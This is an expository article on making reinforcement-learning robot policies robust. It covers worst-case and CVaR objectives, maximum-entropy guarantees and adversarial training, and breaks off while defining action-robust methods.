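# Combining entropy maximisation, adversarial training and domain randomisation to make reinforcement learning policies robust

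## What a robust policy is and how robustness is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Robot engineers usually run this training in a simulator because real robots are slow and break, but the resulting behaviour often fails on the real robot. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, attribute this to the "reality gap", meaning that a simulator only imitates the world and that situations arise in deployment that never came up in training.

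A robust agent keeps performing well when its environment differs from the one it was trained in. Three common ways to make an agent more robust are to reward randomness in its choices (entropy maximisation), train it against an opponent (adversarial training) and vary the simulator (domain randomisation). Many methods combine two or all three. Whether a combination works better than its individual techniques depends on how one defines good performance across many environments, because the usual definitions can rank the same two agents differently.

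### A walking robot as a decision process

Walker2d is a standard test problem in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward. The library and benchmark of robust methods in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a version in which, at each step, the agent receives 17 numbers describing the robot's posture and motion and outputs 6 numbers, the torques at the joints. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. The reward increases with the robot's forward speed, with a small deduction for effort.

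The usual formal model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward function $r$, a distribution over starting states, and the transition dynamics $P$, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. For the robot, $P$ is the physics, so the mass of the torso and the friction of the floor are part of it. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Its expected value is

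$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest $J(\pi,P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the nominal environment, such as a single simulated robot on a single simulated floor. A policy can score perfectly on this objective and still fall over on a different robot. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, each at a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9 in the simulator's units), and tested them across a range of masses. Even slightly different masses made the hopper fall when moving forward, and no single training mass produced a policy that worked across the range. The researchers were not surprised, because deep networks readily exploit any regularity in a simulator.

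### The average, the worst case and CVaR

Suppose that the torso may be lighter or heavier than planned and the floor more slippery. One response is to maximise the average return over a distribution $D$ of environments:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\,[J(\pi,P)].$$

Another is the worst-case objective. Here the designer names an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of environments against which the policy should hold up, and maximises the return in the least favourable of them:

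$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J(\pi,P).$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst given fraction of cases, so it lies between the overall average and the worst case. The invented returns below, for two policies in five equally likely environments, show how these measures differ.

| Environment | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | 80 |
| Light torso | 95 | 80 |
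| Heavy torso | 90 | 75 |
| Slippery floor | 60 | 60 |
| Heavy torso and slippery floor | 5 | 45 |

Policy A has a nominal return of 100, an average of 350/5 = 70 and a worst case of 5. Its CVaR at 40% is the mean of its two lowest returns, (60 + 5)/2 = 32.5. Policy B has a nominal return of 80, an average of 68, a worst case of 45 and a CVaR of 52.5. A has the higher nominal return and a slightly higher average, while B has a higher CVaR and a much better worst case. B's nominal return is 20 points lower because B is more cautious, which the literature calls conservatism.

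As Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, CVaR is itself a milder kind of worst case. It is the lowest average an adversary can produce by reweighting the environments if it cannot multiply any probability by more than $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the chosen fraction. In the table each environment has probability 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the adversary can raise a probability to at most 0.5, so against policy A it puts half the weight on 5 and half on 60, and the average is again 32.5. With $\lambda = 1$ it can change nothing, so CVaR equals the ordinary average. With $\lambda = 0.2$ it can put all the weight on one environment, so CVaR equals the worst case.

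CVaR measures different things depending on whether each case is an environment or a single episode. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes robust reinforcement learning, which deals with unknown environment parameters, from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which deals with randomness inherent in the environment. Each entry in the table is an average over many episodes, so a low CVaR there means that some environments are hard for the policy. CVaR over single episodes would also count falls that the nominal robot has by chance.

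### Uncertainty sets and where the worst-case idea comes from

The worst-case objective is useful only if its uncertainty set is reasonable. If the set includes a floor with no friction, every policy may score close to zero there, and the objective can then no longer be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

Control engineers faced this problem before reinforcement learning researchers did. H-infinity control, developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, judges a controller by its worst-case gain, which is the largest ratio, over all disturbances, of the energy in the system's output to the energy in the disturbance. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses a ratio of this type in adversarial training. It explains that, without the division, an adversary free to enlarge its disturbances could worsen performance without limit and make learning unstable. The more common solution is to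 put a fixed cap on the disturbances, called the adversary budget.

In 2000, Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* applied the H-infinity idea to a learning agent, with a "disturber" that looks for the worst disturbance while the controller looks for the best response. On a linear pendulum task, their algorithm learned the same policy that the analytical theory gives. On the full task of swinging the pendulum up, it still worked under changes in weight and friction that made a standard reinforcement learning controller fail. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained a similar opponent against deep neural network policies on five simulated tasks, including Walker2d.

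Operations research developed a separate worst-case approach, the robust Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain. Grand-Clément dates the first paper to 1973 and the field's active period to the mid-2000s. The uncertainty set often contains every value within a margin of error around transition probabilities estimated from data. If the set contains the true dynamics with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the optimal policy's return is at least its computed worst-case return.

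Most exact algorithms in this field also assume rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the transitions out of each state independently of the other states. A robot's torso mass violates this assumption because the same mass applies in every state. Under rectangularity, the policy would have to guard against a robot that is heavy in one posture and light in the next, which is more pessimistic than the actual problem. Without the assumption, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Methods for robots therefore approximate the worst-case return by sampling environments or by training an opponent to find bad ones.

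Memory also affects the return a policy can guarantee. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent returns every second step to a fork where one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. An adversary fixes beforehand which action is rewarded. A policy that looks only at the current state can do no better than choose each action with equal probability, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its worst-case return is about 2.37. A policy that remembers the result of its first choice can pick the rewarded action from then on, and its worst-case return is about 4.29. A walking robot with memory could likewise infer from its first few steps that the floor is slippery, so a comparison between robust methods is hard to interpret if only some of the policies have memory.

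### Four kinds of shift

More than mass and friction can differ between training and deployment. Chen and colleagues classify such shifts by where they occur in the interaction between agent and environment, and four of their categories matter most for robot control.

- A dynamics shift changes what follows from the same state and the same executed action. Examples are a heavier torso, a slippery floor or a push from outside.
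- An observation shift leaves the physics alone and corrupts the policy's input, through sensor noise, a constant bias or a deliberate attack.
- An action shift alters the command on its way to the motors, as when a joint delivers less torque than the policy asked for.
- A timing shift, or latency, delays the observations or the commands, or makes the interval between decisions irregular.

An action shift can be treated as a dynamics shift, since the same command in the same state has a different result. An observation shift cannot be treated this way, because the policy no longer receives the true state, and two different postures may produce the same reading. It requires a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a rule for how states generate observations. Delay breaks the Markov property in another way, because the next state depends on a command issued some steps ago.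 The current state and action are then not enough to predict the next state unless the agent keeps track of its recent commands.

These differences are a reason to doubt that protection against one kind of shift carries over to another. Latency can be especially harmful to a machine that has to balance, because a late correction ends in a fall, whereas in a slower task it would only cause a detour. When Chen and colleagues tested a hopping robot with delays of one or two control steps, it lost about two-thirds of its score.

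### Base algorithms and the places where a technique can enter

Robustness techniques modify an existing learning algorithm, the base algorithm. Three names recur.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much one update can change the policy. It then discards the batch and collects a new one. PPO's predecessor is TRPO, which Rajeswaran and colleagues used for the hopper. PPO maximises return, and many implementations add a small bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices, to keep the agent exploring.

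SAC (soft actor-critic) stores past experience and reuses it many times. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the future return of an action. It maximises return plus policy entropy, with the entropy multiplied by a weight called the temperature or entropy coefficient.

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) also reuses stored experience, but its policy outputs a single action for each state. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. It adds random noise to actions while exploring and has no entropy term.

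Only SAC, then, maximises entropy by design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that SAC users get whatever robustness entropy regularisation provides without implementing anything extra. Domain randomisation with SAC therefore combines two techniques, even where its developers present it as one. An experiment that compares it with domain randomisation on PPO varies the entropy term along with much else, which complicates the comparison.

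All three algorithms repeat the same loop: run the policy in some environment, score the result, and update the network. A robustness technique can change the objective, by adding an entropy term or replacing the average with CVaR. It can change the training experience, by drawing a new floor friction for every episode or letting an opponent push the robot. Or it can change the optimisation procedure, for example by alternating updates between the policy and its opponent. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish methods that change the learner from methods that change the data. Splitting the first group into changes to the objective and changes to the update procedure gives the three categories used here.

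Techniques can be combined because changing one part of the training setup usually leaves the other parts free to change. A programmer can keep SAC's entropy term, randomise the friction and add an opponent without rewriting any of the three. Some techniques affect more than one part, though. A learned opponent alters the training experience and also requires a second learner with its own updates. Combining techniques does not necessarily improve performance, because each addition changes the problem that the others have to solve.

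### Why held-out tests need their own scores

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) observed that researchers commonly trained and evaluated their agents on one fixed environment. Robustness experiments vary the environment, and the test variations may or may not have occurred in training. Testing on environments similar to the training ones is usually called interpolation, and testing on environments outside the training distribution is called extrapolation. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds an intermediate case, in which the test combines values, such as a friction and a gravity, that each occurred in training but never together. *Contextualize Me* (2022) tested two agents on CartPole, a simple balancing task, with varied pole lengths and control intervals, and found neither reliable on new combinations or outside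 the training distribution.

Chen and colleagues' tests on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, show what a clean separation looks like:

| Factor | Training range | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of the robot's links | 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | 1.5 times nominal |
| Torque noise, share of the effort limit | up to 10% | 20% |
| Action delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

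The same evaluation also varies motor gains and pushes, but only up to the edge of the training range, so it does not test how the policies extrapolate on these two factors.

A single average over all test settings hides this distinction. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) uses such an average and acknowledges that it includes the training settings, which matters little there because there are only a handful of them. Under domain randomisation, however, the training range may cover most of the test range. A policy that scores 90 on the 80% of settings inside its training range and 20 on the rest averages 76, even though it fails in nearly all new settings. The average also favours the method whose training range is closest to the test range, which can give a combined method that includes domain randomisation an advantage over one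 that doesn't.

A reported worst case may also overstate robustness. An experiment tests finitely many settings, so the lowest score it finds is at or above the true minimum over the uncertainty set. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead report the 10th percentile of returns, which is steadier but more lenient.

A policy also needs to be tested against opponents it did not meet in training. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. Two of the methods had learned to stabilise an inverted pendulum against their training adversary, but both failed against the new one. Their policies had adapted to one particular opponent, which a test against the training adversary would not have shown.

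## What entropy maximisation protects against

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning methods, such as SAC, maximise return plus policy entropy. Researchers had noticed that the resulting policies often cope with changed environments, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, set out to prove that they should. The protection is exact for certain changes in the reward. For changes in the dynamics, which matter more to a robot, the theory gives only a partial guarantee, and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

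### The maximum-entropy objective

The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and largest for one that gives every action the same probability. With two actions the maximum is log 2, about 0.69. For continuous actions, such as joint torques, an integral replaces the sum. The maximum-entropy objective adds this quantity to the reward at each of the $T$ steps of an episode, weighted by the entropy coefficient $\alpha$:

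$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;P,r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right].$$

If the task consists of a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(r(a)/\alpha)$. If two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, the policy takes the better one almost always with $\alpha=0.1$, 73% of the time with $\alpha=1$, and only 52% of the time with $\alpha=10$. The same rule holds in a longer task, with the reward replaced by the total reward and entropy the agent can expect after taking the action. The policy therefore gives a sizeable probability to both of two routes to a goal with nearly equal returns, whereas an ordinary agent has no reason to keep the slightly worse one.

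Adding noise to a finished policy does not have the same effect as training it with entropy maximisation. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents to cross a flat area in which some regions near the start were penalised. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic beside the penalised regions and became more random in the second half of the episode. When they added an L-shaped obstacle that was absent in training, this policy often went around it, while the ordinary policy always hit it. Random noise could also get the ordinary policy past the obstacle, but it pushed the agent into the penalised regions.

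### An exact guarantee for changed rewards

Eysenbach and Levine's first theorem concerns an adversary that leaves the dynamics alone and changes the reward function from $r$ to $\tilde r$. With $\alpha=1$, the worst return that this adversary can inflict on a policy equals the policy's maximum-entropy objective:

$$\min_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right]=J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;P,r).$$

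For a single decision, the set $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}$ contains the reward functions for which

$$\sum_a \exp\big(r(a)-\tilde r(a)\big)\le 1.$$

The adversary tries to make the reward low for actions the policy takes often. The exponential penalises this heavily, so the adversary must compensate with higher rewards for rarely chosen actions. Its best choice is $\tilde r(a)=r(a)-\log\pi(a)$. The average of the extra term $-\log\pi(a)$ over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, which gives the equality. In a task with many states, the constraint applies to the average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states and small ones elsewhere.

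Eysenbach and Levine's worked example is a two-armed bandit, a task with a single choice between two arms. The first arm gives a reward of 2 and the second gives a reward of 1. The table shows the results for four policies, and its last column uses a corrected set of rewards, explained below.

| Probability of first arm | Expected reward, original rewards | Entropy | Worst case, original set | Worst case, corrected set |
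|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.69 | 2.19 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.58 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 0.33 | 2.23 | 1.53 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |

The policy that chooses the better arm 73% of the time has the highest worst-case reward and also maximises reward plus entropy. The adversary's best response to this policy gives both arms a reward of 2.31, so the agent can't gain by changing its probabilities.

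A worst case of 2.31 is strange, however, because neither arm originally paid more than 2. The reason is that the original rewards are not in the set: leaving them unchanged makes the sum of exponentials 1 + 1 = 2, which is over the limit. Every member of the set in fact pays at least as much as the original for each arm. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, traced the problem to a missing constant. They measure how far the policy is from choosing uniformly at random, which amounts to subtracting $\alpha\log|A|$ from the entropy bonus, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The condition becomes

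$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{r(a)-\tilde r(a)}{\alpha}\right)\le 1.$$

The original rewards now satisfy the constraint, and the adversary can lower the reward for some actions if it raises the reward for others. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how policies rank, so training is the same and only the guarantee differs. In the bandit, the adversary sets both arms' rewards to 1.62 against the policy that pulls the first arm 73% of the time. It can cut the first arm's reward to 1.31 against a policy that always pulls that arm. Mixing the arms lowers the expected reward by 0.27 under the original rewards but raises it by 0.31 in the worst case.

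The constant also determines whether a larger entropy coefficient expands or shrinks the set of rewards against which the policy is robust. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine reached the surprising conclusion that the set shrinks, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that the corrected set grows. In the bandit, the adversary can cut the first arm's reward by at most $\alpha\log 2$, which is 0.07 for $\alpha=0.1$, 0.69 for $\alpha=1$ and 6.9 for $\alpha=10$. A high coefficient therefore protects against larger changes in reward, but the guaranteed return falls as the set grows, and the policy becomes more random.

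*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the opposite direction. It starts from a set of possible reward functions and derives the penalty on the policy, or regulariser, that gives the same worst-case return. If the transitions are known, this penalty depends only on the policy, so an algorithm can solve the worst-case problem about as fast as an ordinary problem, without searching for the worst reward at every update. Brekelmans and colleagues obtain a larger set with a different shape for the same penalty, so a penalty does not correspond to a unique set.

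*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) tested the idea by training SAC on altered rewards and measuring its return on the true ones. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, SAC did better with some entropy regularisation than with none, but the highest coefficient tested gave worse results. The proofs do not predict the coefficient at which results start to get worse. They guarantee a return under the worst reward in a set, and the true reward need not resemble that one.

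### A weaker guarantee for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem covers dynamics shifts, but the policy has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t].$$

The second term is the entropy of the next state, so it favours places where the dynamics are already noisy and the adversary has less to exploit. If the original reward is always positive and the entropy of the next state is finite, then for every changed environment $\tilde P$ in a certain set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$,

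$$J(\pi,\tilde P)\ \ge\ \exp\big(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;P,\bar r)+\log T\big).$$

The proof reduces changed dynamics to changed rewards. Eysenbach and Levine write the return in the changed environment as an average over episodes from the training environment, with each episode reweighted by how much more or less likely the change makes it. Taking logarithms turns the reweighting into a sum of per-step terms, which enter the objective exactly as a change in reward would. The argument of the first theorem then applies, and the adversary's penalty again becomes policy entropy.

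Taking logarithms makes the result a lower bound instead of an equality. Without the entropy terms and for a fixed sequence of rewards, the bound is $T$ times the geometric mean of the rewards. Two steps with rewards of 4 and 1 give a return of 5 but a bound of 4, and a single reward near zero brings the bound close to zero.

The theorem requires a different reward, which limits what it implies for ordinary use of SAC. If the dynamics are equally noisy everywhere, the entropy of the next state is constant, and the user can train on $\frac{1}{T}\log r$. Training on $r$ itself then still gives a guarantee, but for a return measured in $\exp(T\,r)$, up to a constant factor. For a walking robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, that return is very different from the one the user wants to protect. Deterministic simulators with continuous states do not strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions, because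 the entropy of their next state is not finite.

In this theorem, the adversary's budget $\epsilon$ limits the average, over the states visited, of a divergence that is large when the adversary makes a common transition rare. For discrete states and actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove that $\epsilon$ is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode. If a policy chooses evenly between two actions for 100 steps, $\epsilon$ is therefore at least 69. Intuitively, a policy that spreads its probability over many actions depends little on any one transition, so spoiling that transition affects only a fraction of its episodes. They conclude that a user who wants protection against larger changes should raise the entropy coefficient. Many SAC implementations adjust the coefficient automatically to keep entropy above a target, and that target sets a minimum for $\epsilon$.

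The divergence is missing the same constant as the reward set, so unchanged dynamics have a divergence of $\log(|A||S|)$ per step, where $|S|$ is the number of states, rather than zero. A positive budget therefore does not ensure that the set contains the training environment. Eysenbach and Levine point out that their set differs from those used in H-infinity control and in most work on robust Markov decision processes, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to those more conventional sets. They also acknowledge that the pessimistic reward is hard to estimate when the noise varies from state to state.

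*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* later ruled out a stronger theorem of the same form. It proves that no bonus that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics, such as policy entropy, can turn the nominal return into the exact worst-case return over a set of dynamics. If every state gives the same reward, the return is identical under all dynamics, so the bonus must be zero. Since the bonus does not depend on the reward, it must also be zero for every other reward function.

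The randomness of the policy does not reflect how good or bad the possible next states are, such as whether a slip ends in a fall or a sidestep. Derman and colleagues therefore need a second penalty to cover uncertain transitions, one that depends on the value function (the expected future return from each state), which is why they call the method "twice regularized". An extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), turns the method into a learning algorithm that does not need a model of the environment and tests it on small discrete problems and physical control tasks.

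An entropy bonus can also make an agent's worst episodes worse. The paper on state entropy proves that, for any entropy coefficient, there are tasks in which the bonus lowers CVaR over single episodes by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose one action always returns 10, and another returns 122 with probability 90% and −1,000 with probability 10%, for an average of 9.8. An agent without the bonus takes the safe action. With $\alpha=1$, the maximum-entropy agent takes the risky action about 45% of the time, because the averages are almost equal, and so loses 1,000 in roughly one episode in 22.

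### Experiments with changed masses, obstacles and targets

The experiments matter more here because the theory leaves so much open for dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two action-robust methods from Tessler and colleagues (2019) that train a policy against an opponent that interferes with its actions. They used Tessler's own benchmark, in which three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) have different masses in testing than in training. They repeated training with five random seeds and ran each policy for 30 test episodes. SAC with a large entropy coefficient did at least as well as the action-robust methods, and sometimes better.

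The comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy, because the action-robust methods used DDPG, an older base algorithm. Eysenbach and Levine therefore tried to strengthen those methods with larger networks, TD3's second critic and more exploration noise. None of these changes helped much, except that larger networks made PR-MDP the best method for heavy versions of the hopper. Eysenbach and Levine did not build an action-robust version of SAC, which would have isolated the effect better.

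Their other dynamics tests mostly compare maximum-entropy training with ordinary training:

| Task | Change in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push a puck to a goal | Obstacle between start and goal | The maximum-entropy policy often went around it; the ordinary policy almost always hit it |
| Push a puck to a goal | Puck displaced in a random direction after 20 steps | Only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large displacements |
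| Press a button | Button appears closer or further away | The maximum-entropy policy was more robust |
| Insert a peg in a hole | Hole moved to the worst position within a given distance | Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm |

The obstacle experiment comes closest to a controlled test of entropy. Both agents used the same SAC code, with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for one and 0.00001 for the other. The obstacle was three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly halfway between the puck's starting point and the goal. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes in training, and some of them still worked. The button task used a coefficient of 10, a thousand times that of the maximum-entropy puck agent. Whether a coefficient is large depends on the scale of the reward, so a value that makes one robot robust cannot simply be copied to another. The button test was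 technically an observation shift, because the researchers changed the button's position only in the policy's input.

The peg experiment is the most demanding, because the researchers searched for the worst hole position separately for each finished policy. They used CMA-ES, an optimiser that repeatedly samples candidates and moves towards the best ones, here the positions where the policy did worst. With shifts of up to 1 cm, both policies succeeded nearly every time. Eysenbach's (2021) summary of the work, *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, reports that with shifts of up to 2 cm the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded in 95% of trials, while the ordinary policy almost never did. Beyond 2 cm both failed. The search avoids the weakness of testing a policy only against an opponent it met in training, but it varies only the hole's position, so it does not show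 how the policy would cope with different friction or a weaker motor.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested the reward theorem on four standard control tasks. SAC and a method without an entropy bonus both earned high ordinary returns, but only SAC did well under the worst-case reward. However, the worst-case reward is $r-\log\pi$, whose average is reward plus entropy, so the test scores agents on nearly the same quantity that SAC maximises. The result confirms that SAC optimises its objective, but it is little evidence of robustness to the mistakes a designer might make in specifying a reward in practice.

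The analysis and the experiments both indicate that the benefit appears only with relatively large entropy coefficients. A SAC user who has tuned the coefficient for the highest nominal return may therefore have little protection. The guarantees apply to the stochastic policy, and the first theorem requires that policy to give every action a positive probability. Someone who trains with SAC and then always executes the most likely action loses the guarantee, as the bottom row of the bandit table shows. Eysenbach does not claim that maximum-entropy training outperforms purpose-built robust methods. The main advantage of maximum-entropy training is simplicity, since it adds one coefficient to tune and no second learner.

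### The entropy of visited states

Random actions do not always lead to different routes. A robot that deviates slightly to the left at one step and to the right at the next may stay close to a single path, and a large obstacle on that path will stop it every time. State entropy regularisation addresses this problem by rewarding variety in the states that the agent visits:

$$J_{\text{state}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(d^\pi),$$

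where $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the policy visits over its episodes, with later states counting for less.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves that this bonus also corresponds exactly to a worst case over rewards, but with a better-informed adversary. Under policy entropy, the adversary chooses its changes in each state based on the action probabilities there, whereas under state entropy it uses the agent's visits to all states and lowers the reward where the agent spends most of its time. The entropy coefficient determines how much the adversary can concentrate its reductions. When the coefficient is close to zero, the adversary can lower the reward in each state by at most its budget. When it is very large, only the average reduction across states has to stay within the budget. With 100 states and a budget of 0.5, the adversary could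 then lower the reward in a single state by 50 and leave the others unchanged.

For changed dynamics, maximising state entropy gives a lower bound similar to Eysenbach and Levine's, but with the constant that puts the training environment inside the set of dynamics it covers. Adding policy entropy with the same coefficient weakens the bound without changing the set. Nobody has shown that either bound is tight, so the weaker bound does not prove that policy entropy is harmful in practice.

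The researchers tested three changes on an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent learns to walk from one corner to the opposite one. For each type of entropy, they used the largest coefficient that reduced the nominal return by less than 5%, and they evaluated 25 training runs for 200 episodes each.

- When a long wall blocked part of the grid, the agent with state entropy did significantly better than agents with policy entropy or no entropy bonus.
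- When the researchers scattered seven small obstacles, both types of entropy helped, and policy entropy had a slight advantage.
- When they moved the goal, policy entropy helped and state entropy helped more.

They then repeated Eysenbach and Levine's puck experiment with a slightly different obstacle. The state-entropy agent again succeeded much more often, while the policy-entropy agent mostly ran into the obstacle. This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which policy entropy was enough to get the puck around the obstacle. The base algorithms may explain some of the difference. Eysenbach and Levine used SAC, which includes the entropy of future actions in the value of the current one, whereas the later experiment used PPO, whose usual entropy bonus covers only the current state. The 5% limit on lost nominal return may also have kept policy entropy too low to produce several distinct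 routes.

The design of this test somewhat favoured state entropy. The researchers computed it only from the puck's horizontal position, and varying that position helps the puck get past an obstacle in its way. An engineer who does not know which change to expect would have to guess which features are relevant.

That choice also affects how many episodes the method needs. The agent has to estimate state entropy from the distances between the states it visits. With $n$ episodes, the error of this estimate is proportional to $n^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, while the error for policy entropy is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes for policy entropy, and also for state entropy on the puck's two coordinates. For all 17 numbers that describe Walker2d, the same formula gives a factor of $2^{17}$, or about 131,000. Implementations usually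 avoid this by selecting a few features or compressing the state first.

Training with state entropy alone was unstable, so the agents in the main experiments also had a policy-entropy bonus. To separate the two effects, the researchers took a policy trained with both and continued training it for two million steps with state entropy only. Its policy entropy dropped considerably, but its return and robustness hardly changed. In this task, policy entropy seems mainly to have kept training stable, while the variety of routes provided the robustness.

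Maximising state entropy can be counterproductive when the agent estimates it from too few episodes. If the agent uses a single episode, it scores highest by taking the longest possible route and visiting many states along the way. It can do this by repeating the same detour every time, which leaves it with only one route that is worse than before. In the puck task, agents that used only a few episodes per estimate lost much of their advantage and could do worse than agents with policy entropy. Their nominal returns hardly changed, so the loss showed only when the researchers added the obstacle.

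## Training against an adversary

Unlike maximum-entropy training, adversarial training deliberately exposes the policy to outside disturbances. A second learner, the adversary, looks for the pushes, altered commands or false sensor readings that lower the policy's return the most, and the policy learns to cope with them. The two have to be well matched, because a policy learns little from a weak or predictable adversary, and an overly strong one can keep it from learning the task at all.

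### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto and colleagues started from the idea that a modelling error acts on a robot like an extra force. For example, if the floor has more friction than it had in simulation, this acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands the worst forces of a given size may therefore also withstand many errors in the simulated masses and frictions, without the designer having to list them all in advance.

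In their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the policy $\pi$ and the adversary $\nu$ observe the same state at every step and act at the same time. The policy chooses joint torques $a_t$ and the adversary chooses forces $b_t$. The policy receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, so the two play a zero-sum game:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right].$$

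The researchers choose where the adversary can push. It acts on the foot of Hopper (the one-legged robot), on both feet of Walker2d, on the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, and on the pole of an inverted pendulum. Training then goes as follows:

1. Initialise both networks at random.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes with both players, and update the policy for a set number of iterations.
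3. Hold the policy fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary for a set number of iterations on the negated rewards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for 500 rounds on most tasks, and keep only the policy.

The adversary has to keep learning because a policy could adapt to a fixed opponent. On the pendulum, it learned the less obvious strategy of pushing in the direction of travel when the cart moves fast under an upright pole. The cart must then speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and may run off its track. A push against the motion would be easier to handle because the cart could slow down.

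In RARL, the user sets the adversary's maximum force by hand. Pinto's published example code for the pendulum sets it to 6. Pinto and colleagues relate this limit to CVaR because an adversary that minimises return steers training towards the worst episodes, and a stronger adversary steers it towards a smaller and worse fraction of episodes. The correspondence is loose, as no formula converts a force into a fraction. Pinto and colleagues also warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that in the extreme case the adversary can always prevent success.

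The experiments compared RARL with plain TRPO, training 50 policies per task from different random starts. When the researchers changed the torso mass or the friction after training, RARL's return fell less on most of the robots. RARL also did better when they froze each finished policy and trained an adversary against it. The best RARL policy often did better even in the nominal environment, with returns of 5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d. On Hopper and Swimmer (a three-link swimming robot), the two methods were about equal. These tests show an advantage over training without disturbances, but they don't compare RARL with random forces or domain randomisation, so they don't show whether the forces had to come from a learned adversary.

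### Adversaries that interfere with actions

RARL requires a simulator in which an outside force can act on chosen parts of the robot. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary act through the robot's own motors instead. They define two versions, each with a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 as the budget. If the policy chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $b$, the robot executes

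$$\text{PR-MDP:}\quad \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha\\ b & \text{with probability } \alpha\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \text{NR-MDP:}\quad (1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b.$$

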